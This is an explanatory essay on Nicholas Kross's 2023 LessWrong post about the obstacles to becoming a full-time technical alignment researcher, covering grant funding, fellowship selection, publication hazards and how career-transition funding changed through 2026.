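# Nicholas Kross on the barriers to becoming a full-time alignment researcher

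## The 2023 post and the situation it described

Technical alignment researchers try to make AI systems reliably pursue what their developers and users intend. Some work experimentally, training existing models, testing them, or trying to work out what the pieces of a neural network compute. Others work on theory, looking for mathematical accounts of goals, agents and concepts that would still apply to systems much more capable than present ones. In early 2023, only a few hundred people did either kind of work full-time.

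Nicholas Kross wanted to become a full-time alignment researcher. Kross had a computer science degree, a full-time programming job and a particular interest in the work of John Wentworth, an independent theorist who studies abstraction, roughly how an agent can summarise a complicated world in a few high-level concepts. On 25 May 2023 Kross published "Why I'm Not (Yet) A Full-Time Technical Alignment Researcher", a list of eleven numbered points followed by a request for advice. Few people in Kross's position had written down so exactly where they thought they were stuck. The post went up on LessWrong, a discussion site where much theoretical alignment work first appears, and on the Effective Altruism Forum, which serves a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good. It received modest attention, with 39 vote points and 21 comments on LessWrong. Wentworth's guide to entering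 the field, most of which Kross had read, has 348 points there.

### Who paid for alignment research

A newcomer in early 2023 had four main ways to be paid for alignment research. AI laboratories such as OpenAI and Anthropic and nonprofits such as Redwood Research and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the oldest group working on alignment theory, hired researchers. Universities paid PhD students. Charitable funds gave grants to independent researchers, who are self-employed and choose their own questions. Fellowships, which are fixed-term training programmes, paid stipends to people doing research under a mentor.

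For someone with Kross's interests the independent route mattered most, and the standard advice on it was Wentworth's. In *How To Get Into Independent Research On Alignment/Agency* (2021), Wentworth described making about $90,000 that year, with grant applications that took a day to write and answers that came back in about a month. The best funder for such work, in Wentworth's view, was the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), a charitable fund that has paid many individuals to enter or do AI safety work. Applicants had to make their plan and their skills *legible*, meaning that someone at the fund could check them from outside. Wentworth passed on a rough model from one of the fund's managers, under which a successful applicant had usually done one of three things:

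- written an application that showed a real grasp of the alignment problem and a real strategy, which was rare;
- supplied a reference from somebody the managers knew and trusted;
- put material online, typically LessWrong posts, that showed the same grasp and strategy.

Wentworth expected most newcomers to depend on the online material.

Wentworth wrote for people who already had the technical skills, which probably meant a graduate-level education but not necessarily a PhD. Before applying, they would need to read the field, settle on a strategy, post about it and respond to criticism. Wentworth had left a data-science job in late 2018 and received a first grant in late 2019, and guessed that someone with the same background who knew from the start what they were aiming for would need a few months. Even on this optimistic estimate, readers needed enough runway (the time a person can live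 on savings at a given rate of spending) to cover months without pay. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, the large AI safety funder since renamed Coefficient Giving, advised more patience. He wrote on Cold Takes in February 2023 that people should avoid rushing into a mediocre fit and, if necessary, build skills outside AI until a great fit came along.

The fellowship in Kross's story is MATS, then called SERI MATS, which pairs new AI safety researchers with experienced mentors. For summer 2023, SERI MATS (2023) advertised four weeks of online training followed by two months of research in Berkeley, with stipends that had historically been $6,000 and $16,000. The organisers' ideal applicant knew the field as well as someone who had finished an introductory alignment course and had done technical research, generally at postgraduate level. They encouraged people who didn't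 meet this standard to apply anyway. Selection depended mainly on earlier research experience and on written answers to questions, some of them hard, that most of the mentors set for their own applicants.

### Earlier forms of the complaint

Kross had raised the same difficulty a year earlier. The fourth item in *A Quick List of Some Problems in AI Alignment As A Field* (2022) concerns how people become good enough at alignment to be hired. MIRI turned away applicants who lacked the skills, other organisations were small and selective, and independent research depended on what Kross called a patchwork of grants. People who knew enough to win a grant had already studied for a long time without pay, usually alongside a job or a degree. Kross admitted to being caught in the resulting trap, in which people took odd career and financial risks in the hope of becoming secure enough to do alignment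 full-time. More cautious people would save for years in an ordinary job, or decide they were not good enough and give up. Kross thought this was a bad way to select people for a field that values caution. Kross asked for a programme outside academia that would pay people to study full-time even if they had little legible evidence of their ability, and would screen them with tests if necessary.

Readers replied that some of this existed. One pointed to CEEALAR, which offered free accommodation, free food and a moderate stipend. Another, commenting on the Effective Altruism Forum copy of *A Quick List*, wrote that broadly competent people with no experience could get funding to build skills far more easily than Kross had supposed, and called this a strength of the field. Kross was pleased and partly persuaded, mentioned the discussion of grants in Wentworth's guide, and hoped to be able to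 concede the point fully one day.

That day had not come by about March 2023, when Kross had a note pinned to the top of a LessWrong page for short posts. The note describes a loop in which Kross needed slack, meaning spare time and energy, to show any ability, but had to show ability first to get slack through a grant or an easier job. Better-paid programming work also required slack, since it called for home projects, night classes or certificates. Kross also complained that people in the field had an incentive never to discourage newcomers, but also never to help them much until they showed signs of ability.

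The obvious way out is to save money first and then use the savings to buy the time. Kross announces four problems with that plan and lists five:

1. Kross's wages allowed only very slow saving, while Kross mostly expected advanced AI in less than 15 years.
2. Cheap land and a shed would lower the sum needed, but the land had to be legal to live on, near groceries, connected to the internet and affordable within a year, and Kross did not know where to find it.
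3. Savings run out, so the plan works only if Kross turns out to be good enough to earn a living from alignment or some other flexible work. Kross was unsure of that, and neither a coaching call nor many conversations at a conference had settled it.
4. Mathematical research is said to need a kind of energy that fades after about 25, which makes years of saving expensive.
5. Tiredness was already harming daily life, and Kross did not want to endure five more years of it.

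The third problem carries the most weight, because more money does not remove it. A person who doubts their own fitness for research can settle the doubt only by trying it properly, and the trial is what the savings were for. The fourth is the weakest, since it rests on a reputation that mathematics has and on no evidence about alignment research. (Wentworth was 29 when the guide appeared, and argued there that the field had recruited too many very young people and too few with broad technical knowledge.)

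In another note on the same page, Kross considered a possible way around the loop, a grant of about $30,000 to build a website collecting everything known about technical alignment. The work would teach Kross the field, show what Kross could do, and help other researchers. Kross wanted the money in advance, without having to demonstrate anything first, and wondered who in their right mind would provide it.

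### The argument of the post

In the May post, Kross sets out the loop as a chain of reasoning. Kross has to pay for rent and food. Most full-time researchers are not independently wealthy, so they need a grant or a salary. Funders and employers will want evidence beforehand that the applicant knows what they are doing, and Kross calls it nearly a tautology that this evidence has to be legible.

The first kind of evidence Kross considers is ideas. The recommended route, as in Wentworth's guide, was to write on LessWrong, read other people's work, talk to them, and keep going until "eventually it's enough, I assume". Kross objects that good alignment ideas may also speed up capabilities research, which makes AI systems more powerful whether or not it makes them safer. Kross calls such ideas exfohazardous, a word that was then less than a year old. In *Don't use 'infohazard' for collectively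 destructive info*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2022) wanted to keep "infohazard" for information that a person would rather not hear, such as the ending of a novel. Yudkowsky settled on "exfohazard" for information that is safe for its holder but could do harm if others learned it, such as the genetic sequence of smallpox. If alignment ideas can be exfohazardous, legibility and security conflict at least some of the time, and Kross thought the conflict especially likely for work on abstraction.

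Kross asserts this more than argues it. The post gives no example of a dangerous idea, and Kross says only that the reasons may or may not follow in later writing. Commenters disputed, among other things, whether researchers should hold back such ideas. Two facts from Wentworth's guide weaken this step in the argument. Kross was afraid to extend Wentworth's line of work in public, but Wentworth published most of it on LessWrong. Applicants can also explain a strategy to a fund's managers in the application, which the public never sees. Kross's post doesn't mention this option, though the fund manager thought few people explained their strategy well.

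Kross next considers demonstrating skills rather than ideas, since employers and funders do not expect every newcomer to have published papers, but finds the options inefficient. A new machine-learning algorithm would prove technical ability but might also advance AI capabilities. Public notes on a lot of technical reading would mostly show diligence rather than a talent for research. Some other technical project might work, but it would take time away from original research, and Kross thought there might not be many years left in which that research would matter. The same objection applies more strongly to becoming rich first, a goal to which Kross admits having already devoted an embarrassing amount of spare time.

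Of the abilities Kross already has, the ones that fit on a résumé are ordinary: some software engineering experience at companies and a knack for debugging. Kross's best abilities, by Kross's own account, include fast learning, very broad general knowledge, curiosity, a habit of looking for ways a plan could fail, and coming up with ideas. No employer has a test for these, and Kross wishes there were one for the kinds of thinking that alignment research requires. This part of the argument is hard to assess, because readers of the post can't observe these abilities any more than funders can, and someone who wrongly believed they had them would write the same paragraph. Kross seems aware of this, which is presumably why Kross wishes for a test instead of asking to be trusted.

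Kross's measurable abilities fall short, in Kross's view, of the "world-class" level that MIRI and OpenAI seem to select for. Kross lists a bachelor's degree from the Rochester Institute of Technology with a minor in mathematics, a score above 700 on the mathematics half of the SAT (the American university entrance test), an internship that involved TensorFlow (a library for building neural networks), and some partly forgotten machine-learning courses. For most of these, Kross asks whether the credential is impressive or sufficient.

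The next three points are about energy. Kross has an irregular sleep cycle and is tired after work, even though the job is remote and comfortable, and writing clearly about alignment is itself work. Kross has ADHD, and medication helps during the day but disturbs sleep if Kross takes it to do research in the evening. Poor sleep also seems to weaken working memory. These points affect all the earlier ones, because essays, demonstration projects and further study are ways of producing evidence after work, when Kross has few good hours.

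In the eleventh point, Kross wishes for a collaborator, another smart person who knows more formal mathematics and could help with the proofs and the writing. Kross raises the suspicion that this amounts to having the ideas while somebody else does the work, and grants that there is a little truth in it. Kross does not know whether anyone would give a job or a grant to half of such a pair.

Every step of the argument is plausible, and several are clearly right. But the conclusion requires every route to fail, and Kross shows only that each is difficult. Kross also never discusses getting a reference from a trusted person, a route included in the fund manager's model. Kross does not report having been refused a grant or a research job, so the argument is a forecast of how funders and employers would respond, though Kross had good reasons to expect a poor response.

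### Qualifications, and a reason for hope

The post lists Kross's legible qualifications as of 24 May 2023, nearly all with caveats. Kross had attended the meetings of an AGI Safety Fundamentals course, a reading group for beginners, but had skipped the project and much of the reading. Kross's excuse was some research and writing for Nonlinear, a nonprofit, which is also on the list. Kross had contributed code to a tool for testing language models at EleutherAI, an open research group, but believed that somebody there had to rewrite it. The degree, the minor and the test scores appear again, along with commercial experience in software engineering and testing. Kross also knew a little TensorFlow and PyTorch, but not enough to build a small network from memory.

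The last two items were still in progress. Kross was writing entries for Open Philanthropy's AI essay contest and was about to start the online part of Wentworth's group in that summer's SERI MATS. Kross mentions the fellowship in only one line, though it counts against parts of the argument. Rocket, Gil and colleagues (2023), who ran the programme, report that 461 people applied that summer and 69 entered the training phase, about 15 per cent. Kross had therefore got into a selective programme with a thin record, through a process that relied heavily on written answers. This was close to the test-based, paid entry route that Kross had asked for in 2022. It also brought Kross into contact with Wentworth, who had received several LTFF grants, knew some of the people who decided on them, and could in principle supply the missing reference.

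Getting a place did not remove the barriers, however. The training phase asked for ten hours a week for two weeks and then forty hours a week for two more, which is hard to combine with a full-time job. One reader of the SERI MATS announcement understood that Wentworth was one of two mentors who planned to reduce their groups before the Berkeley phase. Rocket and colleagues found that, even at the end, 75 per cent of participants still regarded their publication record as an obstacle. Their figures on formal education are more encouraging for Kross, since 37 per cent of the cohort had no more than a bachelor's degree.

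Despite the eleven points, Kross was cautiously optimistic and hoped to be doing alignment research full-time within a year or two. One reason was the example of Tamsin Leake, who had gone from making independent video games to running a grant-funded alignment nonprofit in what Kross called "a shockingly short timespan". Leake announced the nonprofit in *Orthogonal* as a European organisation for theoretical alignment work and described its founder as a researcher with LTFF funding. The organisation was so new that carado's post of 5 May 2023, *Orthogonal's Formal-Goal Alignment theory of change*, called the announcement recent. Leake had also considered the problem of dangerous ideas, and proposed that the group normally publish its work as unlisted posts. Leake's example shows that someone from outside the field could enter it quickly in 2022 and 2023, though not how many others tried and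 failed.

Kross closes the post by asking readers what they recommend, and whether the list is too paranoid or too modest, whether it is missing one or two key things, or whether Kross is bound to be a burden on any project. In a later comment, Kross mentions having thought through alignment questions in SERI MATS. Kross's profile on the same site still describes theoretical alignment as something for free time, though it may be out of date.

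### Which barriers the post argues for

Kross argues at length for two barriers, the need for outside money and the need for proof of skill. The post says little about two others that often come up in discussions of the field, shortages of mentors and of jobs, and it is not evidence of either. Kross never says that newcomers lack mentors, and only wishes for a partner with stronger mathematics, who would be a collaborator and not a supervisor. Rocket and colleagues, however, gave mentors' time as the main limit on how many good applicants they could accept. Kross also never says that there are too few jobs. The post mentions only the high standards of two employers and gives no count of vacancies, applicants or grants. The 2022 list was a little more direct, remarking that organisations were small.

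Much of the chain would apply to almost anybody moving into alignment from an ordinary job. They need an income, funders want evidence, evidence takes time, and the time has to come out of evenings and weekends. One reader of the 2022 list wrote that they were in the same position and were trying to find more energy to study around a nine-to-five job. The fear of publishing affects a narrower group, people whose ideas might be useful to capabilities researchers. It would hardly trouble someone who planned to repeat a published experiment or improve a safety test. Kross's sleep and medication are personal circumstances, but similar ones are not rare. Rocket and colleagues named undiagnosed ADHD and feeling like an impostor among the things that can keep people out of AI safety, and employed a community manager partly for that reason. Wanting a mathematical partner makes sense for a theorist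 who has more ideas than formal training, but much less for an engineer who wants to run experiments.

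## The replies to the post and the sums behind them

The most useful reply came from Thomas Larsen, a guest manager at the LTFF who helped to decide on grants. Larsen wrote that the fund was often keen to pay people 70 per cent of what they would earn in industry to try out alignment research for about six months, and could then keep supporting those who did well. Larsen encouraged Kross to apply. Kross, who said the LTFF was already on the list of places to try, was very glad to hear that it still made trial grants. People in the field call this an upskilling grant, and it answers a large part of the post because it pays for the time in which a newcomer produces evidence.

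Larsen said the 70 per cent was meant to discourage grift, since grantees work with little supervision and a full salary would attract people who wanted the money more than the research. Another reader asked whether the fund paid the market rate once a first grant had gone well. Larsen replied that it sometimes did, but that 70 per cent remained the norm. Exceptions depended on the quality of the research, whether the person needed the money (for example, because they had a family or lived in an expensive city), and the salary they were giving up. Someone who could earn $300,000 would probably get less than 70 per cent of that, while someone who could earn $50,000 might get all of it or more.

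The fund's managers describe the same rule in *April 2023* (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), their report on grants from January 2022 to April 2023. They say they apply it especially to new and unproven applicants, and are more willing to cut a high request than to raise a low one. Oliver Habryka, one of the managers, adds that self-employed people need 20 to 40 per cent more than employees to cover health insurance, payroll taxes and administration. If so, a grant at 70 per cent of a salary is worth between 50 and 58 per cent of it.

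Larsen also suggested work other than alignment research, such as strategy, writing policy, talking to people in government, or testing AI systems for dangerous capabilities. Larsen had made such a move, doing contract research for MIRI before running the Center for AI Policy. In reply, Kross discussed only the grant.

### Living on grants

One reader wanted Kross to stop using the phrase "independently wealthy" because it was vague and the useful question was how much runway Kross had. Kross agreed, and said the vagueness had contributed to the time wasted on trying to get rich. A limited runway takes far less money than independent wealth. For example, a hypothetical person who spends $2,500 a month needs $15,000 for a six-month trial, but $750,000 to live indefinitely on a 4 per cent return.

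Another reader, married with two children, found grants of six to twelve months far too insecure, and advised Kross to avoid taking on obligations and then commit fully. Larsen's rule adjusts the size of a grant for a family but not its length, so a parent on a generous six-month grant still has to find the next one before it ends.

A third reader warned that money had been tight since the November 2022 collapse of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founders had been major donors to AI safety and related causes. The reader advised Kross to apply but not to take a rejection too hard, and hoped Kross could at least take a long leave from work, sleep at whatever hours suited, and see what came of it. Kross was glad that the grants still existed, and imagined filling any gap between them with "harebrained side-business ideas". Another reader guessed that the LTFF still made upskilling grants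 but had raised its standard.

### The fund's standard in 2023

That guess was correct. The Long-Term Future Fund's managers score each application from −5 to +5 and fund those whose average clears a threshold. The fund's *What Does a Marginal Grant at LTFF Look Like?* (2023) gives the threshold as 2.0 before November 2022, 2.5 until July 2023 and 2.9 in August. Bergal and colleagues estimate that the higher standard would have ruled out 28 per cent of the grants they had made earlier in 2022. Applications rose from 35 a month in late 2021 to 90 a month in early 2023. Between March 2022 and March 2023 the fund received 878 applications and funded 263, or 30 per cent.

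In the same post, Linchuan Zhang, one of the managers, describes a common kind of application close to the threshold. A student or recent graduate of a leading university wants to do independent research, take an introductory course or read widely before changing career. They have been to reading groups and seem more competent than average, but nothing about them is exceptional. Zhang thought a typical application of this kind fell just above the old threshold of 2.0 and a little below 2.5. Kross had a less prestigious degree than these applicants, but more work experience and a place at SERI MATS. By Zhang's account, the grant Larsen described was real, and someone like Kross would have been a borderline candidate for it in May 2023 and a weaker one by August.

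The post also lists invented but representative grants, sorted by how much money the fund would need before it paid for them. A six-month stipend of $40,000 for a junior software engineer to continue alignment research at a well-known institution is in the last group. The fund would reach that group only if it had $10 million to spend in six months, more than it had ever spent in that time. It would pay for a four-month stipend of $7,500 for a physics PhD student moving into AI safety if it had $1 million. The examples blend real applications and leave out most of the detail about the applicants, so they are a rough guide at best, but a low cost and a strong degree evidently helped.

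Kross's post appeared just before the worst months. On 3 July 2023 the fund had about $993,000 in reserve, roughly a month's spending, and had put on hold the lowest-rated 40 per cent or so of the grants that cleared its threshold. In an appeal to donors that August, Zhang, signing as Linch (2023), calculated that the fund wanted $6.2 million for the next six months and could expect $2.1 million, leaving it $4.1 million short. Linch attributed much of the fall in donations to the FTX crash, and some to weak technology shares and cryptocurrencies. Competition for grants was also increasing. Habryka said in the appeal that many SERI MATS participants were asking for money to continue their projects, and that their applications were better than usual.

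The emergency was short. By 13 September, the Long-Term Future Fund had received about $3.3 million in donations and matching money from Open Philanthropy, and Linch no longer considered it very short of money for the coming six months. Donors had used up the $3.5 million match by 21 December, according to a note added to *EA Funds organisational update* (Caleb, 2023). But in November the fund was still describing promising applications that it had turned down for lack of money.

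### How many people the money could support

One commenter, a software engineer with a computer science degree, doubted that the LTFF could support many people even in a good year. The fund had granted about $10 million the year before, enough for about 100 independent researchers worldwide at $100,000 a year each. The commenter added that alignment research seldom makes a profit and that governments have traditionally funded such work through universities. The commenter therefore planned to apply to organisations such as Redwood Research and to the LTFF, and to consider a PhD if both failed.

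The figures hold up. The Long-Term Future Fund gave out about 250 grants totaling about $10 million in 2022. In its *A qualitative case for LTFF filling critical ecosystem gaps*, from December 2024, $1 million buys roughly ten person-years, the same ratio the commenter gave.

But Larsen was offering trials, and trials are cheaper than careers. Suppose, purely for illustration, that every applicant earns $90,000. Six months at 70 per cent costs $31,500, and $10 million buys about 317 trials. If a third of them succeed, there are about 106 new researchers, and at $100,000 each their salaries for the next year come to $10.6 million, more than the whole fund. Keeping them at 70 per cent of their old pay, or $63,000 a year, only delays the problem:

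| Year | Researchers kept on | Cost of keeping them | Left for trials | New trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | $0 | $10.0m | 317 |
| 2 | 106 | $6.7m | $3.3m | 105 |
| 3 | 141 | $8.9m | $1.1m | 35 |
| 4 | 153 | $9.6m | $0.4m | 11 |

Once the LTFF is supporting about 159 researchers, it has no money left for newcomers. But if others hire the successful ones, it can pay for 317 trials every year. The commenter's objection is therefore strong if the LTFF is a permanent employer but weak if it is a place to start, and its overall strength depends on how many people organisations can hire.

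Grants in the year to March 2023 averaged $34,600, close to the $31,500 in the example, but the money also went to biosecurity, forecasting and community projects, so the fund could not have paid for 317 alignment trials. The example's one-third success rate is only an assumption. Stipends also varied widely. Bergal and colleagues list $6,000 for six months of full-time study and alignment research in Buenos Aires, $50,000 for six months of upskilling in technical safety, and $110,000 for another person's year of upskilling. Leake, the founder whose example had encouraged Kross, received $30,000 for six months of independent research, close to the amount assumed for each trial.

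The managers intended successful grantees to move on. Linch describes early grants as a chance for applicants to test their fit and prepare to approach other funders. Habryka's remark about SERI MATS participants suggests that many came back. A government-funded PhD would end their reliance on the fund, but it takes years, and applicants also need legible evidence to be admitted. The two routes overlap, since the LTFF also funded some PhD students, including one who received $64,000 to free them from teaching.

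### One upskilling grant

A software engineer who posts as Jay has described five months on an LTFF grant, starting from a position similar to Kross's. Jay had a computer science degree from a university ranked around 1,000th in the world, three and a half years in industry, and half an online course in machine learning. The fund advised applicants who already had a learning plan to spend an hour or two on the application. Jay spent longer, including days agonising over how much to ask for, and eventually offered the fund a choice of 50, 75 or 100 per cent of a contractor's salary. It chose 75 per cent and added money for tutoring and computing.

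Jay hoped to do 25 hours of concentrated work a week but managed about 20 hours of work in total, most of it concentrated. Jay also planned to study a lot of mathematics first, but people at AI safety organisations advised against this, and learning the mathematics alongside the programming worked better. Switching from reinforcement learning to transformers, the type of network behind modern language models, helped Jay get into SERI MATS, in a group that included at least three PhD students from top-20 universities.

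This is good evidence that a grant could take somebody without research credentials into a selective programme. But it is only one success, from someone with a year and a half at Amazon and two years as a senior engineer. Jay did not know whether the application had been an easy or a borderline decision. The grant was probably the $79,120 that Bergal and colleagues list for a Jay Bailey in June 2022, before the threshold rose. At that price, $10 million would fund 126 trials. If no organisation offered a job, Jay planned to ask for another round of funding.

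### Research too risky to publish

Commenters also discussed Kross's fear that good alignment ideas might speed up capabilities research. One quoted an essay which holds that research too dangerous to publish is not effective to do, and that researchers should mostly not look for results that would be bad for other people to know. Kross objected that mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out the algorithms inside a neural network, could well help capabilities researchers and also be essential for alignment. Many other dangerous ideas were less closely tied to alignment, but Kross was not working on or writing about those. The reply was that the essay recommends publishing in cases like Kross's, because unpublished research quickly loses its value and work that could help alignment should be released while it still can. Another commenter was unsure, and wondered whether researchers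 should do the work but keep it from the wrong people.

These positions have different consequences for a newcomer who has to publish to be hired. Someone who avoids every topic that is too dangerous to discuss can publish all of their work, and so can someone who accepts some risk and publishes whatever seems likely to help alignment. In both cases most of Kross's conflict between security and legibility disappears, though the first person may have to give up the topic they care about. If Kross is right that some necessary work has to stay private, a newcomer who does that work will struggle to get hired, because an employer cannot tell a person who is withholding good ideas from one who has none. Sharing the work only with trusted readers helps only those newcomers who already know one.

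A fund can be that reader. The LTFF asks applicants for evidence of skill, but a particularly remarkable application can provide it in place of experience or credentials. The fund also left 52 grants out of its public report at the recipients' request. In July 2022, it awarded $9,000 for a short workshop, partly to assess the hazards of a new alignment research programme.

Three days after the post, Kross made the case about interpretability at more length in *Why and When Interpretability Work is Dangerous* (NicholasKross, 2023), an entry for Open Philanthropy's essay contest. Kross calls such work dangerous when it makes an AI system more capable without making it better aligned with human goals. A clearer picture of a model's thinking is therefore dangerous if it comes with no reliable way to change that thinking. Kross imagines a sealed-off laboratory that studies only interpretability.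 If it publishes nothing, nobody can use its work to make AI safer. If it shares results with a few leading AI companies, they will probably use them to build more capable models, and if it publishes everything, everyone else will probably use the results that way too. Yet Kross also argues that nobody can steer an AI system without seeing what it is doing, so the work may be necessary.

The essay makes a serious objection to sharing research only with trusted readers when those readers are AI companies, but the objection is much weaker when they are grant-makers. Kross names no interpretability result that had sped up capabilities research, and concedes that such work often seemed to be ignored or not very useful in practice. The advice to publish is probably right for beginners, because their early ideas are unlikely to change what large laboratories can do, while not publishing certainly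 deprives beginners of evidence. Nobody commented on the version of the essay that Kross published on the Effective Altruism Forum.

### What Kross did next

The copy of *Why I'm Not (Yet) A Full-Time Technical Alignment Researcher* on the same forum received one reply, from someone building a project for people with the same concerns and constraints, though the project was not yet running. Kross's notes and profiles mention neither the Berkeley phase of SERI MATS nor a grant.

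Kross's list of possible posts shows some contact with Leake's field of work. In it, Kross mentions working with "Orxl", probably short for Leake's organisation, Orthogonal. Two of the ideas concern QACI, Orthogonal's proposal for giving an AI a mathematically defined goal. Kross wanted to write down some very basic requirements for one of its outputs, and to match its parts to problems that earlier writers had raised. Kross planned to finish learning the basic mathematics of causation first.

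Someone on LessWrong also asked about Kross's old complaint that the field never discourages anyone. The questioner compared alignment to startup investing, in which investors encourage many founders because a few may succeed spectacularly. If survival depends on unexpected ideas from unexpected people, the field has a reason to encourage even newcomers who look unpromising. The questioner thought this was probably good overall, and hoped it would make people who failed to get a grant or a place feel less bad. One respondent agreed that many small bets were the best approach, and proposed local groups that would develop their own theories in partial isolation. Another suggested that turning away more than half of all entrants wears down the people who run training programmes and makes them reluctant to expand. A third said from personal experience that scarce money and mentoring go to teams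 that can already show they will use them well, and that funders find it hard to justify betting on somebody without results.

The third answer fits the LTFF's figures best. Several people told Kross to apply, which was easy advice to give, and the fund was approving three in ten applications. The advice was still sound, since an application took an hour or two.

Kross's view of publishing seems to have hardened. In a later LessWrong comment, Kross advised people not to share even failed ideas about AI, because sharing them saves somebody else the time of trying them. Kross added that there was no infrastructure for sharing such research privately, and suggested that somebody apply for a grant to build it. The LessWrong profile mentions alignment work in Kross's free time, and an undated Effective Altruism Forum profile, under the name NicholasKross, lists Kross as a software test engineer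 looking for technical or governance work in AI safety.

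## Grants and fellowships since 2023

By December 2024, when the LTFF published a case for its own continued funding, it was moving away from the kind of upskilling grant that Larsen had recommended to Kross. The fund's managers still believed that many people now working on AI risk owed much of their start to it. But other organisations had begun to do the same job. BlueDot Impact ran introductory courses, MATS supplied mentors, and companies and governments were hiring people earlier and training them at work. The managers expected to make fewer grants to people starting out, and to favour mid-career professionals who wanted to switch fields and people who already had some training. In a typical MATS cohort, more than two-thirds of the participants applied to the LTFF for money.

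The managers mostly welcomed this. They admitted that being a grantee was often a poor experience, and thought that mentors and an organised programme probably helped. But they doubted that anyone would soon replace everything the fund did. People had seriously discussed closing it in January 2022, and almost three years later many of the proposed replacements still did not exist.

### Grants for career-changers in late 2026

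The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) closed in 2026. According to EA Funds, which ran it, the LTFF had made more than 820 grants since 2017, worth just under $35 million, or about $43,000 each on average. *Closing the LTFF* (2026) gives one manager's reasons. Other funders were by then making many career-transition grants, and the managers had other work that seemed more valuable. Unusual grants, including some to individuals, also took disproportionate time and created legal risk for the Centre for Effective Altruism, the charity behind EA Funds.

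Up to three-quarters of the remaining money will go out mainly through Lightcone Commons, a new system in which several donors fund projects on the advice of evaluators they choose. It accepts applications from individuals, and its first round should distribute $15 million to $25 million. The rest, about $1 million, goes to a successor called the Transformative AI Fund. According to EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund* page, the fund makes grants to individuals, typically of $10,000 to $150,000, and supports training for researchers. But EA Funds thinks the field already has plenty of ways to develop people and too few organisations to employ them, so the fund is mostly looking for people who want to start something. Engineers who want six months to study can still apply, but they are no longer the typical applicants.

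That engineer would do better to try Coefficient Giving's *Career development and transition funding*, which pays for independent study, career exploration, degrees and unpaid internships. Its example applicants include a recent physics PhD who wants six months to work through a self-designed machine-learning curriculum and try some interpretability projects, and a software engineer who wants three months to study for security certificates. Applicants submit a proposal and a personal statement of at most 250 words each, and Coefficient Giving aims to review proposals within six weeks. It looks for people who have thought critically about their plans, even if the plans may not work out, and who have skills that could let them contribute a lot.

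One past recipient, Alexandra Souly, was a software engineer at Microsoft until the grant let her leave to take a master's degree in machine learning. She later joined the UK AI Security Institute, where she tests leading models. Coefficient Giving chose which recipients to feature, so Souly's case is weak evidence of how often the grants succeed.

In May 2026 Coefficient Giving began reviewing these applications jointly with BlueDot Impact, initially for several weeks. BlueDot's own *Career Transition Grants* pay $20,000 to $200,000 to people moving full-time into AI safety or biosecurity, and the 84 awarded so far average about $63,000. Applicants need to show that they are "already moving", through recent research, writing, technical work or something comparable. This requirement is a milder form of Kross's loop, because strong work in another field counts and people with no work sample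 can apply and explain what else BlueDot should look at.

BlueDot also makes Rapid Grants of up to $20,000, which can cover living costs and take about 15 minutes to apply for. BlueDot Impact's *Grants* page gives a total of $4.3 million across 1,359 awards, or about $3,200 each. A newcomer could use one to produce the evidence that a larger grant requires, which is an improvement on 2023. But the typical grant is small. Most of the first 77 awards, described in *We've given out $50,000 in rapid grants*, paid for computing, usually a few hundred dollars' worth. That helps someone who has free evenings but no computing budget, whereas Kross lacked the time.

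### The shortage of grantmakers

One practical reason for large funders to prefer fellowships to individual grants is that very few people are available to assess applications. A spring 2026 review of the field's talent needs includes an estimate of 30 to 60 AI safety grantmakers worldwide. A former Coefficient Giving grantmaker spent about 20 minutes on the estimate and had low confidence in it. With programme leaders and advisers included, the estimate was 70 to 90.

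In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruiting post from May 2026, Coefficient Giving expected to direct about $1 billion to AI work that year and thought a new grantmaker would probably move more than $30 million in the first year. Even if that estimate is off by a factor of two, each grantmaker is responsible for a great deal of money. Moving $30 million in grants of $40,000 would mean making 750 grants in a year, with less than three hours for each, even without reading any rejected applications. A grant to a fellowship can support a hundred newcomers at once, and someone else chooses them.

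Some people doubt that more grantmakers would solve the problem. In *Closing the LTFF*, the departing manager argues that the larger constraint is noticing important things that others have missed. The writer Scott Alexander, who sometimes evaluates grants for another funder, replied to the recruiting post that he could immediately name five organisations able to use another $10 million each. He also asked why Coefficient Giving couldn't hire some of the many bright young people who want to work for such charities. The reply was that it did hire people straight from university, but could take only so many before it needed more experienced managers. Another reader pointed out that the graduates cited as examples had all gone to Harvard or Oxford.

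80,000 Hours' career guide *Grantmaking for AI safety* says there is no well-developed training route into grantmaking. MATS offers a partial route, described in *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*, in which fellows work as junior grantmakers.

### More places and longer odds

Fellowships have grown quickly, but the number of applicants has grown faster. MATS's *B1 — How many applicants made it to each stage?* gives 2,203 applications and 126 offers for summer 2026, a success rate of 5.7 per cent, down from about 15 per cent in Kross's summer. Over that period, the number of places almost doubled, while applications almost quintupled.

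Some fellowships are harder to enter than MATS. The spring 2026 review found many with acceptance rates below 3 per cent, although its author had not yet published the research behind that figure. In *Should I Apply to a 3.5% Acceptance-Rate Fellowship?*, Pivotal, which runs a research fellowship, estimates its own rate at about 3.5 per cent and says that many programmes accept between 1 and 5 per cent.

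Someone who applies to five programmes with a 4 per cent chance at each would have an 18 per cent chance of at least one offer if the decisions were independent. The real chance is lower for a typical applicant because a weak record counts against them everywhere. Applying also takes time. In *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results*, yeedrag (2025) recorded spending 22 hours on one unsuccessful MATS application, including 13 on questions for particular mentors. MATS also required two references, another form of outside evidence.

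Successful applicants can be paid very well. Anthropic's fellowship offered $3,850 a week for four months to cohorts starting in May and July 2026 (Almeida, 2026, *Anthropic Opens AI Safety Fellows Program With $15K Monthly Compute*). That comes to about $65,000, roughly twice what a six-month LTFF trial would have paid someone earning $90,000. MATS's autumn programme was shorter, running for ten weeks from 28 September in Berkeley or London, according to the listing *MATS Autumn 2026*. Fellows with ordinary jobs usually have to leave them for such programmes, with no guarantee of work afterwards.

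The review's author expected 2,000 to 2,500 people to finish technical research fellowships in 2026, but found that many programmes admitted fewer people than they had room for. When a programme rejects hundreds of applicants and still has empty places, the rejected applicants may not have been good enough, or the programme may have failed to recognise those who were. The author suspected that the second happens often. Even the best methods of assessment predict job performance only moderately well, staff with thousands of applications can spend little time on each, and similar programmes look for different things. Someone MATS rejects might therefore suit another fellowship but never find out.

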